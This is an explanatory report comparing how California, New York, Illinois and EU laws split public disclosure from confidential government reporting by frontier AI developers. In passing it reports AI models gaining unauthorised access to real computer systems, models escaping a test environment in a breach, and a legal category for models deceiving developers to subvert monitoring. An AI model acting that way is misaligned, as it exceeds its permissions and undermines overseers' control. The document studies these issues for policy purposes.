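# Public disclosure versus confidential reporting to government in AI regulation

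## What AI developers disclose, and to whom

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, know a good deal about the dangers of their models that outsiders cannot easily find out. They publish some of this information, report some of it privately to governments, and keep the rest to themselves. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now dictate some of these choices. Companies, legislators and researchers disagree about what developers should disclose and to whom.

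AI developers can disclose information publicly, where anyone can read it, or report it confidentially to a government body that can or must withhold it from the public. Confidential reporting usually depends on a public-records exemption, a rule that allows or requires an agency to refuse a citizen's request for the document.

### What a developer knows

The most general document a developer holds is its risk-management plan, which names the catastrophes the company worries about and the precautions it will take as its models become able to cause them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Past that threshold, the company promises to filter what the model will answer,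 control who may bypass the filters, and protect the model's weights (the file of numbers that is in effect the model) from theft. Companies publish these plans, which GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, calls a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules.

Developers also disclose test results. Before releasing a model, a developer measures what it can do, often by having specialists attempt something dangerous with its help, and reports the results in a document called a system card. Developers sometimes announce results earlier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's plan, a model is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in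 many well-defended systems without human guidance.

Companies tend to publish outlines of their security arrangements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra in September, has one sentence on stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has about two pages on the security of the company's model weights, immediately after an appendix that it removed entirely from the public version.

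Incident records are logs and write-ups of things that went wrong. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was testing the models with their cyber safeguards off, and a misconfigured test environment at a third party let the models reach the internet. The state laws require developers to report the most serious events of this kind, known in the laws as critical safety incidents.

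Finally, a developer may hold an internal-use assessment, which is its judgement of the catastrophic risk from models it uses inside the company, whether or not it releases them.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, adds facts that exist before the model does: the planned dates of training, the computing power, the location of the data centres, and the names of outside testers. Belfield points out that companies already have all this on file, so sharing it takes little work. One objection to sharing is that some of the information is a trade secret, meaning that it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Another is that some of it is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

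### Who might be told

The widest audience is the public, which includes journalists, customers, competitors and anyone planning an attack. Vetted researchers and auditors are a smaller group and see more, under a duty of confidence. A legislature is narrower still, though what it learns may become public in a hearing. Civilian agencies, such as a commerce department or a state emergency office, come next, followed by defence and intelligence agencies. The most restrictive option is to keep the information within the company.

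Information sharing between rival developers falls outside this scale. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the agreement in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum distinguishes this sharing, which is continuous and runs in every direction, from incident reporting, which is triggered by a specific event and runs only from company to authority, usually because a law requires it.

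People in the field use the word "transparency" for almost all of these. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) uses it to mean publication on a company website, with redactions. OpenAI's August post on Astra refers to being transparent with the public and with "the safety and security communities", and also promises testing by unnamed government agencies. Anthropic's scaling policy has an item headed "internal transparency", under which at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports. A company can therefore keep a promise of transparency without disclosing anything to outsiders.

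### One finding in different hands

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the results of weapons tests on the model. Its summary says that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. The body of the card is more hedged, saying that the company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes the threshold, and treats it as if it does.

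The evidence is mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past gene-synthesis companies' order screening. It met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Biology experts gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. Most of them used an earlier version with its refusals removed.

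Anthropic published all of this, so the public can compare the model with its predecessor, ask whether the safeguards are adequate and dispute the method. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, for example, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more of its tests with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. But readers who have only the scores cannot tell whether an expert who gave a 2 should have given a 3. They would need transcripts of the sessions to check, and the transcripts could also serve as a tutorial.

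An auditor could read the transcripts, rerun the tests, and then say publicly, without repeating the dangerous parts, whether the conclusion holds up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did roughly this on a different subject, Anthropic's account of the risks of automated research. For *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers used five passages missing from the public version and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, and they tried to mark where non-public evidence had shaped their conclusions. They could not order Anthropic to change anything, and an auditor's influence comes mostly from being free to publish.

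Legislators could ask why the company released the model at all, and could change the law if they disliked the answer, but getting the answer is harder. After the July incidents, members of Congress complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had disclosed some information but not the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions that Anthropic had still not fully answered, including whether the company, having reviewed 141,006 test runs, could now affirm that there had been no other such incidents.

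A civilian agency that receives filings from several developers can see patterns that aren't visible in any single filing, such as three companies' models crossing the same threshold within a few months. It can also warn those who need to know without sharing the full filing. For example, it could tell a gene-synthesis firm that models are learning to design sequences that evade its screening. The agency can require a fix only if its legislature has given it that power.

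Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to build such a weapon and which step has stopped them so far, which would let them judge, as no other audience can, whether this model would help with that step. Security agencies may also want the capability themselves, and they are customers of the companies that would be reporting to them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department, in a dispute with Anthropic, cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk; hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The dispute was over military use, not safety filings, but a department that can penalise a supplier in this way differs from a safety office as a recipient of those filings.

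If the company tells no one, its own staff decide how strong the safeguards should be, and outsiders cannot judge whether they decided well. The same problem arises where published documents are redacted. Before issuing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had a Claude model check the draft against internal records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company redacted in full an incident that the model had rated among the most informative. Anthropic does commit to disclosing that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

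### Models that stay inside the company

Releasing a model is a form of disclosure, because academics, rivals and hobbyists then probe it and find things its system card left out. A model kept inside the company is subject to neither that scrutiny nor any duty that begins with release. Anthropic's 2025 proposal, for example, would require developers to publish a system card at deployment.

This gap has grown more important as companies have kept their strongest models internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed their employers could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal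 use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That year's breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, supports this point, because unreleased models were responsible for it.

Outsiders depend heavily on the developer's word about unreleased models such as Anthropic's "Model 2". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company used the model heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and had no plans to release it. In its risk report, quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic rates the model "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

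Anthropic's scaling policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. The company makes that determination itself. The policy doesn't require it to publish anything about a model below this threshold, and nobody outside the company has access to the model to test it.

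### The Seoul commitment and the three views

Sixteen companies tried to state a general rule on disclosure at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included the leading American developers and China's Zhipu.ai. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise public transparency about how they manage severe risks, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the commitments, they should still share fuller detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as appropriate.

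The commitment is voluntary, and the company that holds the information weighs whether to disclose it. Belfield examines what the rule would require for each possible disclosure, and the division between what to tell the public and what to tell the government is clearest for security. A developer could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which of five standard security levels it has reached and what physical, personnel and technical measures it used. For training dates, computing power and datasets, Belfield describes the commercial cost and the public benefit of disclosure but does not decide which is greater.

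There are three main views on what AI developers should disclose, and to whom. The first is that developers should publish safety information by default and withhold only what would be harmful to publish, because outsiders need the information to check what developers are doing. The second is that developers should report the sensitive part to government in confidence, because officials can act on details too dangerous or too valuable to publish, and companies will be franker in private. The third is that government should never be the only outsider who knows, because it can use exclusive knowledge of a company's weaknesses to extract concessions that no law requires, and nobody else is in a position to object.

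## How current laws divide public from confidential information

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union divide public from confidential information in roughly the same way. Developers publish their general safety plans and a summary of what they found before each release, and they report incidents to a government office in confidence. The three American states also collect confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The laws differ over how quickly a company must report, how much evidence the government gets, and whether anyone else sees it.

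California passed the first of the state laws, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois copied much of its wording, but their laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, California has the only state reporting system in operation.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish

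The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.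 The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a risk-management plan like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had. It must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks from internal use. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

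The developer must then follow what it has published, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. This gives developers some reason to write vaguely, since a specific promise is easier to break. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include seven basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement.

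"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that keeps a model to itself therefore never has to publish a report on it.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

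Developers may redact any of these public documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows. They must also keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to send it to anyone. Developers decide which redactions are necessary, and the Act doesn't assign any official to compare the redacted and full versions, though the Attorney General might obtain the full version in a lawsuit.

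### What California receives in confidence

Companies send two kinds of filing to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The first is a report of any critical safety incident, which all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be a police force or a public safety agency rather than Cal OES.

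An incident report contains four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list does not include the cause of the incident, the company's response or any logs. A company that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs both groups to the same confidential online portal. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

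The second kind of filing is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Large developers submit these summaries to Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office in writing. The Act gives the office no express power to demand the underlying assessments.

Apart from incident reports, this is the only filing the law requires on unreleased models. Earlier versions of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments. The Assembly committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the change to confidential summaries among several amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Other amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The final division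 between public and confidential information was therefore partly a political compromise made in the last weeks of the session.

Cal OES must restrict internal-use filings to staff with "a specific need to know" and protect them from unauthorised access. The Act has no similar rule for incident reports, which Cal OES or the Attorney General may share with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

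Section 22757.13(f), in the version on CounselStack, exempts both kinds of filing from the California Public Records Act, along with whistleblower reports from employees who work on these risks. The company can still publish its own reports. The exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES, so a 24-hour warning sent to a local police department would need another exemption, such as the one for investigative files.

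California's constitution requires legislators to justify any limit on public access to official records. Their stated reason for exempting these reports is that releasing them could endanger the public or hamper the handling of an incident. That would justify withholding the dangerous passages of a report, but the exemption covers every report in full, even those with nothing dangerous in them. The justification does not mention trade secrets.

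*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the thinking behind this arrangement. Companies have much of the relevant technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The text of the Act provides much more fully for this trust than for the checking. An official with a four-item report and a quarterly summary can notice that something is wrong, but would usually need the company's help to find out what. The study says that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

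### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four categories of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

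The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. It is the only category that can apply before anyone suffers harm. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an episode has "materially" increased the risk.

These definitions leave out a lot. The first category would not cover a foreign intelligence service copying the weights of the world's most capable model if nobody was hurt. A model that escaped its developer's control and caused $200 million of damage to computer systems would not fall under the third, which requires bodily injury, and would probably not fall under the second, whose threshold for property damage is $1 billion. Whether a company must report an event like the 2026 Hugging Face breach depends on this wording.

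The Assembly committee's analysis shows that the gap was deliberate, since a late amendment narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The Act's whistleblower chapter kept a slightly wider definition that also covers a theft of weights if it causes property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the Act protects but does not affect what companies must report.

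### The annual report and the penalties

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last report. It must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The public should be able to read the reports, since the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies owe, has a column for a link to each one filed.

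Few companies train models of this size, so anonymity is hard to preserve. If the report gave the month and type of an incident, people in the industry could probably work out which company was involved. Cal OES can avoid that only by keeping the report vague. A report of no incidents would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that what went wrong fell outside the four categories.

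Cal OES's annual report covers only incidents. The Act has no provision for publishing anything from the internal-use summaries, even in aggregate, so Cal OES could receive years of worrying quarterly summaries without the report reflecting them. The Attorney General produces a separate annual report on whistleblower filings, under similar restrictions.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Large developers face it if they fail to publish or file a required document, fail to report an incident, make a prohibited false statement or fail to follow their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Developers below the threshold must report incidents but face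 no penalty under this clause if they don't.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to follow California's law more closely. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened, but legislators won stricter terms on both. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

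The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from postponing its report by prolonging its investigation. The four categories of incident are the same as California's, so New York will receive reports of the same narrow set of events sooner than California does.

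New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which is a regulator. Large developers fund the office through assessments and file statements identifying their owners. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" in its rules, so it might be able to make confidential information public without a new law. California's Act gives no such power to Cal OES, which is an emergency service.

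New York requires companies to publish documents similar to California's, but its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Internal-use summaries are due every three months, as in California, but in New York the office must agree to any other schedule. New York exempts incident reports from its freedom-of-information law, and the exemption still applies if the office shares them with another government body.

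The exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers assessments filed under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a lawyer's commentary, repeats the cross-reference. A court would probably read the clause as legislators intended, but someone seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption does not apply.

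New York's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028. It will contain anonymised and aggregated incident data, as in California, and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety". The latter would let officials describe trends in the internal-use summaries, subject to the same bans on revealing trade secrets and security details. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

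### Illinois

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's ownership filings and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, while the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so that duty also appears to start in January 2027.

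The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, and it gives developers 72 hours to report one after they reasonably believe it has occurred. They must send each report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Because voters elect the Attorney General separately from the governor, who controls the agency, neither official can suppress a report without the other knowing that it exists.

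The larger change is that every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the sections on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of all the documents the company has published, but the company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict their note-taking and copying.

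Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary of the audit's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The emergency agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted copy, and the developer may make the same redactions if they ask for access to the report. The private auditor can therefore see more than the state can. The auditor is also the only outsider under any of the three state laws with a right to check whether a redaction was justified, although its job is to assess the developer's compliance and it can't publish what it reads.

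Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers amended the terms on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information to address concerns from Senate Republicans, the non-profit Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency.

The Act exempts five kinds of record from disclosure under the Illinois Freedom of Information Act: incident reports, internal-use assessments, unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers that the state obtains, and whistleblower reports. The Illinois law also has a faulty cross-reference. The last item refers to whistleblower reports under section 30, but that section doesn't deal with whistleblowers, whose protections are in section 20.

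The first annual report is due by 1 January 2029 and, like New York's, can include other information relevant to safety. Penalties also match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for any later one.

### The European Union

The EU gives its regulator much more information. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and mitigate those risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later.

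Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company that signs that chapter gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, by the time it puts a model on the European market, a Model Report. The report covers the company's assessment of the model's systemic risks, its test results, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it to. By contrast, most of the information that American state governments have about a released model is public on the company's website.

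The public gets less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. However, the Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which the state laws don't mention.

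Serious incidents under the AI Act also cover more than California's critical safety incidents. They include death or serious harm to health, even of a single person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code gives companies two days to make an initial report of a disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. The five-day deadline covers theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

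Companies then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Together, the reports are supposed to cover the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. This is far more than California's four items, and enough detail for an official to question the company's account.

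The European rules are weakest on models that companies use internally. A Model Report is due when a company puts a model on the market, but the Code has no equivalent of the quarterly summaries of internal use that American states receive.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects intellectual property and trade secrets, inspections and audits, and public and national security. Officials may request only the information they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's general law on access to documents still applies to the Commission's files. It lets the Commission withhold a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The American exemptions have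 no such test, so a requester in California can't argue that the public interest outweighs the harm.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million.

### The four systems compared

| Law | What developers publish | What they file in confidence | With whom | How fast | Who may see the filings |
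|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report for each deployed model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use assessments | Cal OES | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if life is in imminent danger. Summaries: every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Cal OES staff, on a need-to-know basis for internal-use filings; other government bodies that receive incident reports from it |
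| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule. Summaries: every three months or on an agreed schedule | Authorised staff for internal-use filings; other government bodies at the office's discretion |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | As in California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Incidents: 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule. Summaries: every three months or on another schedule | Staff of both bodies, on a need-to-know basis for internal-use filings; other government bodies that receive incident reports. Auditors see the developer's unredacted documents |
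| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Report where necessary; summary of training content | Full framework; full Model Report; serious incidents | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Model Report: by market launch. Incidents: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Officials and others under the Article 78 duty of confidence |

A large developer will usually be subject to all of these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because companies operate their models across the country. California's 15-day reporting deadline will matter less from January 2027, since a company that has reported to New York and Illinois within 72 hours gains little by reporting to California later.

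A federal reporting system could change which governments receive incident reports. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then meet California's reporting requirements by complying with the federal ones, which need not include a report to the state. New York has a similar clause but requires that the state receive a copy of each report at the same time as federal authorities. Illinois does not require copies, but it will accept a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

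SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract barred a company from disclosing an incident involving a model it had supplied, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident to Cal OES.

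## The case for publishing safety information to everyone

Some supporters of public disclosure want companies to publish more than the state laws require, and sooner. They accept that companies must withhold certain details, but think everyone should be able to see the rest.

### Two proposals

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a broader California AI bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. But they agreed that the public knew too little about what AI companies were building. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed four measures that governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

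- telling the public when a company first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan
- publishing the goals and principles that the company trains its models to follow
- publishing safety cases, which are a company's arguments that its models will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe
- protecting employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks

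A company could keep secret how it achieved a capability, and the federal AI Safety Institute could announce the capability without naming the company. Companies could also redact their safety cases to protect intellectual property. No regulator would have to approve a safety case, because it would be published so that scientists and the public could evaluate it.

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal is narrower. It would require the largest developers to publish their risk-management plans, certify that they are following them, and issue a system card with each model they deploy. Companies could redact sensitive information in the plan and anything in the system card that might compromise public safety or the model's security. Anthropic suggested the rules might apply to companies with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. SB 53 contains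 most of the same elements.

The main difference is timing. Under Anthropic's proposal, the public would learn what a model can do only when the company releases it, if it ever does. Ball and Kokotajlo would have the company tell the public as soon as it knows. Kokotajlo later guessed that three to nine months typically pass between those two points. Neither list of measures includes reports of safety incidents.

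### Many readers find more errors

Kokotajlo made a fuller case for openness in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months. During that time, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Those executives and officials would have a motive to believe they had not taken any huge risks.

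His remedy is to publish the safety case, keep it up to date, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models the company uses internally. He estimates that this would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to the search for problems.

Publishing a safety case could help catch its errors because more people would read it. Suppose a safety case contains an error that any one qualified reader has a 5% chance of noticing. Five reviewers working independently at a government agency would have a 23% chance of catching it, while 100 independent readers would have a chance of more than 99%. Real readers are less independent than this, since many have the same training and make the same assumptions. More readers also produce more false alarms, which someone has to sort through, and they can't find errors in passages that the company has redacted.

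Outsiders have already found apparent errors this way. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to comply with SB 53, which says that OpenAI will give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a small non-profit, compared this framework with the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards assigned any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law and had assessed the models under a separate framework. The Midas Project replied that the separate framework doesn't assess loss of control.

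The Midas Project needed only public documents to find that an assessment was missing, but a wrong assessment would have been harder to detect. To judge whether OpenAI's models were under control, it would have needed the kind of access that Kokotajlo proposes.

### Others can hold a company to its word

Once a company publishes a promise, anyone who learns that the company has broken it can say so. Only the officials who receive a confidential filing can compare it with what the company does, and an employee who has never seen the filing can't know that it is false.

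Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it is following its published plan, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who reported the lie. Anthropic also wants a legal duty to publish because companies could otherwise withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful. Customers can also use published promises, by choosing a different supplier or writing the promise into a contract.

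Courts may also hold companies to what they have said in public. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's public assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight were misleading. A safety claim made only to Cal OES could not have supported this allegation, because it could not have misled customers.

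In a lawsuit like this, the state must prove both what the company publicly promised and what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

### Voters and legislators can judge whether to change the law

AI companies often say democratic deliberation should decide AI policy. Ball and Kokotajlo reply that this is impossible if the public and many experts "have no idea what is being built". They worry that uninformed voters and legislators could pass laws that do more harm than good, or fail to act when they should. Anthropic likewise argues that publication could give policymakers the evidence they need to decide whether to regulate further.

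Confidential reporting makes it harder for legislators to work out which rules are needed. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will tell the state's legislators about incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form. Legislators may learn from this that something is going wrong, but not which rule would have prevented it. Even if officials brief them privately, voters can't judge whether their representatives responded sensibly.

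The Hugging Face breach gave legislators a specific event to respond to. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, people could compare the event with the wording of SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover it, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). However, this debate began only after the attack, and SB 53 had done nothing to ensure that the public would hear about it.

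### No reader gets an advantage

If only a company and a few officials know what the company's strongest model can do, they can use that knowledge before anyone else can object. Ball and Kokotajlo call this a power imbalance "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". Publication removes the imbalance by giving the same facts to everyone, including the officials' political opponents.

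Kokotajlo doubts that telling only the government would be much of a check. He argues that even executives who wanted power for themselves would have reason to tell the President about their secret project. A President who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew might treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

One objection is that publication also informs foreign governments and rival companies. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make them race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to learn the main facts by spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

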